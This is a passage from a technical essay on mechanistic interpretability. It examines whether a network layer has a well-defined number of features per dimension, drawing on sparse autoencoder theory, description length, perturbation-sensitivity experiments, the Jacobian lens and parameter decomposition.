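Cui and colleagues also state that, in the limit of extreme sparsity, the correct dictionary is the only optimal one with as many latents as features. They assume that no two feature directions have a positive inner product, which limits the layer to two features per dimension. But their loss has no sparsity penalty, so with ReLU latents another dictionary can be equally good, however sparse the features are. For example, if four features in a plane point up, down, left and right, four atoms in those directions reconstruct every point exactly. The same atoms rotated by 45 degrees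 do too, because each opposite pair records the positive and negative parts of one coordinate. An input with a single active feature needs one atom from the first dictionary and two from the rotated one, so a sparsity penalty, or TopK with k = 1, would favor the first.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a guarantee that an autoencoder trained with a procedure called Group Bias Adaptation will reach the right dictionary. The paper analyses training as well as uniqueness. As Shi and colleagues point out, the guarantee assumes that a particular model generated the activations, and finding recognisable latents in a real network does not show that this model applies to it.

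*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, 2025) explains why training can fail. It treats the losses of the main dictionary methods as a single optimisation problem, which is piecewise biconvex. This means that within each piece, the loss is convex in either of two sets of variables if the other is held fixed, but not necessarily in both together. Tang finds that the problem can have several equally good solutions, as well as spurious ones where training can get stuck, and uses this to explain absorption and latents that never fire. Shi and colleagues caution that such results show what can go wrong in a specified model, not that every trained dictionary has these faults.

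The theorems about exact sparse codes also don't apply directly to autoencoders that leave part of the activations unexplained. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allow for some error. They prove that two autoencoders must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if both have a small error on every input and meet three further conditions:

- **Distinct atoms.** The atoms active on any two inputs must, taken together, be far from dependent.
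- **Varied active sets.** For each atom, some pairs of inputs must share only that atom. For any two atoms, there must also be a pair of inputs with no active atoms in common, where one input uses the first atom and the other uses the second.
- **Varied values.** The values of the active latents must vary in as many dimensions as there are active latents.

The six axes for colours and shapes meet the first two conditions and fail only the third, which is consistent with the example of varying brightness and size. The permitted difference between the two autoencoders approaches zero as the reconstruction error does.

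Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. If a dictionary has atoms for "blue", "square" and "blue square", one encoder could represent a blue square with the first two atoms and another could use only the third, and both would reconstruct it exactly. Two analysts with identical dictionaries could then compute different values of ψ.

### The shortest description

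If several dictionaries fit, the analyst could choose the one that gives the shortest description of the data. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) compares this to sending the activations to a friend. The description length is the number of bits in the message, and the best autoencoder has the shortest message among those whose error stays within a set tolerance. If the message has to include the dictionary, this criterion would rule out a dictionary with a separate atom for every input, because that dictionary would take too many bits to send.

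The result depends on how the sender encodes the message. For the coloured shapes, suppose the sender uses 8 bits for each of an atom's six coordinates, then states separately for each latent whether it is active. If a latent is active on a fraction q of inputs, an efficient code needs

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per input for that latent. The latents always have the same value when active, so the values cost nothing extra.

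| Dictionary | Bits for the dictionary | Bits per input | Total for 1,000 inputs | Total for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five atoms | 240 | 4.59 | 4,831 | 46,155 |
| Six axes | 288 | 5.51 | 5,798 | 55,386 |
| Nine combinations | 432 | 4.53 | 4,961 | 45,725 |

The five-atom dictionary gives the shortest message up to about 3,100 inputs, and the nine combinations do after that. The six axes never give the shortest message. The dictionary selected by the rule therefore depends on how much data the analyst collects, even when the data are all of the same kind.

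A better code would exploit the dependence between the latents. The nine inputs are equally common, so log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits per input, is enough with any of the three dictionaries. The smallest dictionary, the five atoms, is then always the best. The six axes would be better if the sender counted only the dictionary's nonzero coordinates, because the axes have six in total and the five atoms have ten. But the axes would lose this advantage in a rotated coordinate system.

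Each way of encoding the message builds in an assumption. Coding the latents separately treats them as independent, and adding length for each nonzero coordinate treats the coordinate axes as special. The result also depends on the tolerance, as did the number of atoms needed to cover a circle. Description length can make a preference for simplicity precise enough to compare dictionaries, but it gives a canonical answer only if something else justifies the coding scheme and the tolerance.

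A short description doesn't imply few effective features either. Bereska and colleagues describe the number of effective features as the size of the alphabet the network uses. A larger alphabet can make messages shorter. For 10,000 inputs, the dictionary with the shortest message has the most effective features of the three.

### A poor estimator or a missing quantity

Someone who thinks each layer has a definite degree of superposition could accept all these failures and blame the autoencoders. Dictionaries might disagree only because autoencoders estimate the true feature directions poorly, just as two thermometers can disagree even though the room has a definite temperature.

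This reply succeeds when a generating dictionary exists. Nelson and colleagues created artificial activations from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, so the correct ratio d/m was 5.3 regardless of what an autoencoder found. Directions learned by ordinary TopK autoencoders from different seeds had an average cosine of only 0.61 after matching. This average rose to 0.999 when the researchers allowed negative latents, discouraged near-dependence among atoms that are active together, and gave the encoder five steps to find the code. Most of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders also missed features that were known to exist. In these experiments, learning unstable or wrong dictionaries was not evidence against the existence of a true one.

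In a trained network, however, nobody chose the directions. Saying that an autoencoder misses the true dictionary assumes that one exists, which is the point in dispute. The uniqueness theorems can't settle this, because they assume a dictionary with certain properties and prove that it is unique. The toy-model tests that support Bereska and colleagues' measure have the same limitation, since the features were known in advance.

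A better test is whether dictionaries converge as their fit improves, because disagreement between autoencoders is inconclusive. If the activations have a generating dictionary that meets Nelson and colleagues' conditions, two autoencoders with very small errors should agree closely. The researchers trained the same variants on one layer of Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time. They compared directions across seeds and, for each input, divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either.

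| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Average cosine after matching | Active latents shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Negative latents allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 63% |
| Also discouraging near-dependence | 0.179 | 0.86 | 53% |
| Also a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |

The variant that had been almost perfectly stable on artificial data reconstructed these activations best but agreed least across seeds. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Alternatively, the activations may have no generating dictionary of this size and sparsity, or they may have one that violates the conditions. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because none of the errors is close to zero and the variants differ in more than their error. A clearer test would use a single method and gradually lower its error, with longer training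 or more latents, to see whether the dictionaries become more alike.

Convergence would be strong evidence that the activations determine a dictionary, but it would not show that the features came from training. In the untrained network with random token embeddings, exactly one feature is active at a time and no two directions are parallel. The theorem for k = 1 therefore applies, and the activations determine all 50,000 directions without any training.

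## Letting the network's computation choose the basis

The activations can determine a dictionary without determining which features the network uses. Suppose the network for coloured shapes has one later neuron that responds when the blue coordinate exceeds 0.5 and another that responds when the square coordinate exceeds 0.5. A second network has identical activations, but its single later neuron responds when the two coordinates add up to more than 1, which happens only for blue squares. Separate directions for blue and square describe the first network's computation well, but a single direction for blue squares describes the second's better.

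The number of features a layer stores may also differ from the number a network can compute with. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of sparse true-or-false tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute every task than a layer needs to store the answers.

Researchers have looked for feature directions in a network's responses to perturbations, in the effects of activations on later words, and in the weights. End-to-end dictionaries also use the network's output, but the analyst still must set their size and sparsity penalty.

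### Pure directions and mixtures

When a network computes with overlapping features, the features interfere with each other. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a network needs a form of error correction that suppresses small unwanted values but lets real feature values through. Such a network should be more sensitive to changes along feature directions than along other directions. In the preprint *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for this difference in language models.

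They took activations from layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, rotated them towards a chosen direction without changing their length, and measured how far the activations in the second-to-last layer moved. Rotations had almost no effect until they were large enough. For each pair of directions, they recorded the angle at which the effect passed a threshold, first for each direction alone and then for mixtures of the two.

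They modelled the response as

F(a₁|v₁|ᵖ + a₂|v₂|ᵖ)

where v₁ and v₂ are the perturbation's components along the two directions, a₁ and a₂ are the network's sensitivities to them, and F is a function of the sum. The full model has a term for every feature, but the researchers expected the other terms to be small because features should be nearly perpendicular.

If p = 2 and the sensitivities are equal, the sum depends only on the length of the perturbation, so a mixture has the same effect as a pure direction and no basis is special. With more features, p = 2 still gives a quadratic form, vᵀAv. If its sensitivities differ, it can single out at most m perpendicular directions, which is too few for superposition. For other values of p, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions reaches the threshold when it is

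2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times as long as a pure perturbation. In the first coloured-shape network, starting from a red circle, an even mixture of blue and square has to be 41% longer than a perturbation along either axis, because each neuron has its own threshold. This corresponds to an infinite p. In the second network the mixture can be 29% shorter, which corresponds to p = 1. The exponent can therefore distinguish two networks that have the same activations.

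The researchers fitted p for six types of direction in Gemma-2-9B. The last column below follows from the mean p and the formula above.

| Directions | How the researchers chose them | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra length of an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | the most active latents of a published dictionary | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
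| MELBO | a search for directions with a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random difference | average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | drawn uniformly | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

Random differences are the most informative control because they differ from the contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept. The result for contrastive directions also held in five other language models and when the researchers changed the layers, the text, the threshold or the measure of the response. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2.

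In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones. So the values in language models could be lower because the candidates are only roughly aligned with the features. But the toy network has just two layers and an unusual activation function, and the researchers place little weight on its exact values.

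These experiments are good evidence that language models are more sensitive to some directions than to mixtures of them, but weaker evidence of superposition. The first coloured-shape network has an infinite p although its features are perpendicular, and the contrastive experiment used only 33 directions in a stream with thousands of dimensions. The researchers also excluded the pairs of contrastive directions that contribute most to measured overlap, those with a cosine of 0.1 or more, because their method makes each pair perpendicular and would have distorted them.

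Leaving the other features out of the formula can also matter. Suppose three features have equal sensitivities and p = 2.4, and their directions lie in a plane 120 degrees apart. The full sum for a perturbation of length 1 along one of them is 1 + 2 × 0.5^2.4, or about 1.38. If the perturbation is rotated 30 degrees away from that direction in the plane, the sum is about 1.42, so the network is more sensitive to the mixture. When feature directions overlap this much, a p slightly above 2 doesn't guarantee that the network is most sensitive along them.

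Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention other possible explanations. The network may have learned to tolerate small perturbations in general, or it may move activations back towards a curved surface on which they normally lie. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that p > 2 seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

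The test can help decide whether a proposed atom is really a mixture, like the direction for blue squares in the first network. It cannot produce the candidate atoms, which have to come from another method. The analyst also chooses the inputs, the layers and the threshold, although these choices made little difference in the experiments. The test gives an exponent for each pair of directions, which cannot replace the number of features per dimension.

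### Directions defined by later words

The Jacobian lens produces its own list of directions, based on the words a language model might go on to produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced it in a study of Anthropic's Claude models. A small change to the activations at one position in a text also changes the final-layer activations at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix that approximates this change. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts to obtain one matrix, J, for each layer. If W_U is the unembedding matrix, the product

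W_U J

has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction, and its inner product with the activations estimates how strongly they dispose the model to produce that token, now or later. For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In several layers, "orange" was the highest-ranked token partway through the copied sentence.

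This list needs no reconstruction loss, but it has one direction for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 512 would give about 98 directions per dimension, the same ratio as for the random token embeddings of an untrained network, and doubling the vocabulary would double it. In the basic method, a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

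Many different weighted sums of the lens directions can give the same activation vector, so the researchers allow only sums of at most k directions, with no negative weights. They describe their choice of k as somewhat arbitrary. They call the set of these sums the J-space. An activation vector's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the rest of the vector is the remainder.

Stretching the coordinates doesn't change the inner products with the lens directions, because the Jacobian changes to compensate. But it can change which point is nearest, and therefore how much of the vector counts as remainder. This isn't a problem in a residual stream with RMSNorm, where the architecture rules out stretches that change angles.

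To test whether the J-space component matters, the researchers first computed a vector for each of many concepts. They recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted their average for other concepts. With k = 16, the J-space component typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item.

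When the researchers swapped only the J-space components, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 5%, even though they scaled both changes to the same size. Swapping the lens directions themselves did so in 88%. The small effect of swapping the remainders disappeared when they prevented this swap from changing the activations along the relevant lens directions.

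Some of this success follows from the definition of lens directions as the ones that affect the model's words. In a more independent test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to produce next. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that require several silent steps of reasoning, but the model's ability to classify sentiment or find an answer in a passage hardly changed.

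The lens directions therefore matter for more than naming things, but they are an incomplete feature basis because the network also computes with information outside the J-space. For instance, the model could continue a sentence with an adjective without "adjective" appearing among the top lens words. The averaging may also hide some useful directions. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect on that word is zero.

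The researchers estimated how many lens directions are active at once by adding directions until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The median in the middle layers was about 25 directions, which together explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explained. This number is comparable to L0, the average number of active latents, so it can't replace the total number of features. The total number of lens directions can't replace it either, because it depends on the vocabulary. Given the text used for averaging, the lens fixes a direction for each token, but the analyst's choice of k affects which directions make up a given activation vector.

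### Splitting the weights

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that methods based on activations have not provided a canonical way to divide a model into reusable mechanisms. Since the weights carry out the computation, researchers have tried to divide the weights instead, an approach called parameter decomposition. The parts must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple.

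*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents an attribution-based method that uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters for an input, then keeps the k most important parts. The method often required extensive tuning to find the correct solution. In a toy model, experimenters can tune it until it gives the known correct answer, but they can't do this in a language model.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the need to choose k. They write each weight matrix M as a sum of rank-one matrices, or subcomponents:

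M ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads its input along one direction, v, and writes its output along another, u. For every input, a small network estimates each subcomponent's importance, g, between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. The network must therefore still work if the unimportant subcomponents are partly or completely missing. A further penalty, with strength β, pushes the importances towards zero.

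The researchers tested the method on Elhage and colleagues' toy model, which stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Of the 20 available subcomponents, only five ended up with a noticeable size, and each matched one of the five feature directions almost perfectly. Dividing five features by two dimensions gives the correct value of 2.5 features per dimension.

They then added a 2 × 2 identity matrix to the middle of the model. This matrix leaves its input unchanged, so the activations before and after it are the same. The method again found five subcomponents in the matrix that writes the features, but only two in the identity matrix. For the same activations, an analyst could therefore count 2.5 parts per dimension from one matrix and 1 from the other.

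The identity matrix has only two parts because the parts must add up to the original matrix. Splitting it by feature would require five rank-one matrices, each of which passes its own feature on unchanged. Each would have a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 1, so the traces would add up to 5, but the identity matrix has a trace of 2. This constraint prevents the method from splitting a matrix indefinitely, the way a dictionary might split a feature. The constraint doesn't determine the two directions inside the identity matrix. The network needs both parts on almost every input, and many other pairs would work equally well.

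### How the penalties change the number of parts

A second toy model computes a simple function of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues found 100 subcomponents in the matrix leading into the neurons, one per input. They found 50 subcomponents in the matrix leading out of the neurons, but these were always active together, so they interpreted them as one component of rank 50. The attribution-based method had found 100 components in that matrix. The researchers blame a poor choice of k for that earlier result, but they had originally been unsure which answer was right, even though it was a toy model.

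The number of subcomponents also depends on β. When β was too low, several subcomponents of the first matrix responded to the same input. When it was too high, the second matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per input and the reconstruction got worse. An analyst could therefore divide the second matrix into 1, 50 or 100 parts, depending on the method, the penalty and whether parts that always act together count as one.

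The researchers argue that, in an ideal case, a β only infinitesimally above zero would be enough to give the right decomposition the lowest loss. This would require noiseless training, exact arithmetic, and unused mechanisms that have no effect on the output. Interference makes the last condition hard to meet in a network with superposition.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the method to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Besides removing unimportant subcomponents at random, they search for the removals that do the most harm, and they penalize how often each subcomponent is necessary. They justify this penalty with a toy model in which 64 small circuits share layers of width 21, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form eight groups, and the matrices in each group add up to another rank-one matrix. Without the extra penalty,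 nothing in the method favors separating the circuits within a group, so it could find eight parts instead of 64, or about 0.4 per dimension instead of 3.

The language model had 67 million parameters, four layers and a residual stream of width 768. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use, with about 205 active at each position in the text. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, in transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate a layer's computation, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

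This is the best evidence so far of a count that doesn't depend on the size the analyst allows. A plausible explanation is that if the method split one mechanism into many narrow parts, the supposedly unimportant ones would still be partly active during training, and their combined output would be wrong. But the count does depend on the definition of "in use". The figure of 9,972 includes every subcomponent with an average importance above one in a million, while the capacity experiment counted those active at least once per million tokens. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The capacity experiment also doesn't show how the count would change with the penalties, although the researchers report a similar pattern in other models after trying many settings.

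The decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. When supposedly unimportant subcomponents were removed at random, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 27% of its training compute. When a search looked for harmful removals instead, the output's divergence from the original rose from 0.8 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160, which means that many of these subcomponents matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches may not be desirable. The analyst must therefore decide how much robustness is enough, which adds another tolerance to the measurement.

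These counts are also hard to convert into a degree of superposition. The model's second layer had 848 subcomponents in use, or 1.1 per dimension of the residual stream. But they belong to six weight matrices, each with a rank of up to 768, so there are only 0.18 per unit of available rank. Neither ratio measures how many features the activations contain. In the pentagon example, five features pass through a matrix that has only two parts.

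Parameter decomposition can fix the directions that the weights read from and write to, except within groups of parts that always act together. The result depends on the training text, the measure of output change, the penalties and the cut-off for counting a part. If the result proves stable under these choices, it could provide a useful count of a network's mechanisms, though that is a different quantity from features per dimension. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that one must first accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy models.

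### Choosing a basis for the task

Perhaps no single basis has to serve every purpose. On the pragmatic view, a basis is good if it works for the task at hand. Leask and colleagues took this position when they suggested choosing a dictionary's size to suit its use.

The best argument for this view is that analysts can test whether a basis is useful without knowing whether it is canonical. Researchers used lens directions to change the sport that Claude named, but these directions would be a poor choice for studying grammar that the model uses without putting it into words. Parameter decomposition is better suited to editing weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues used it to change by hand how their model predicts emotions. A single curve explained the counting of characters in a line more simply than ten separate latents did. None of this work required agreement on one true list of features,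 and insisting on one could make some of these tasks harder.

The pragmatic view is less satisfying when nobody knows the task in advance. Someone looking for unexpected behaviour in a model needs a basis that leaves little out, and a basis chosen for familiar concepts could miss the important concept. This is a good reason to want a complete basis, but not necessarily a unique one, since several bases might be complete enough. Several bases may also suit the same task. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, dictionaries whose directions stayed close to their random starting points worked about as well for editing facts as fully trained ones.

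If the pragmatic view is right, a layer has no absolute degree of superposition. A claim that it has 11 features per dimension would be incomplete without the task and the basis chosen for it. Given the same activations for the coloured shapes, someone who wants to change an object's colour could correctly use the six axes and report a ψ of 1, while someone who wants to detect blue squares could correctly use the nine combinations and report 1.5.

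This wouldn't make the measurement arbitrary. Once a task supplies a list of properties and the analyst fixes the inputs, the decoder class and the tolerance, other analysts can check how many of those properties the layer represents in superposition. They could also use the same list to compare two layers. But a task that involves more properties could give the same layer a higher packing degree, and the pragmatic view provides no reason to treat either value as the true one.
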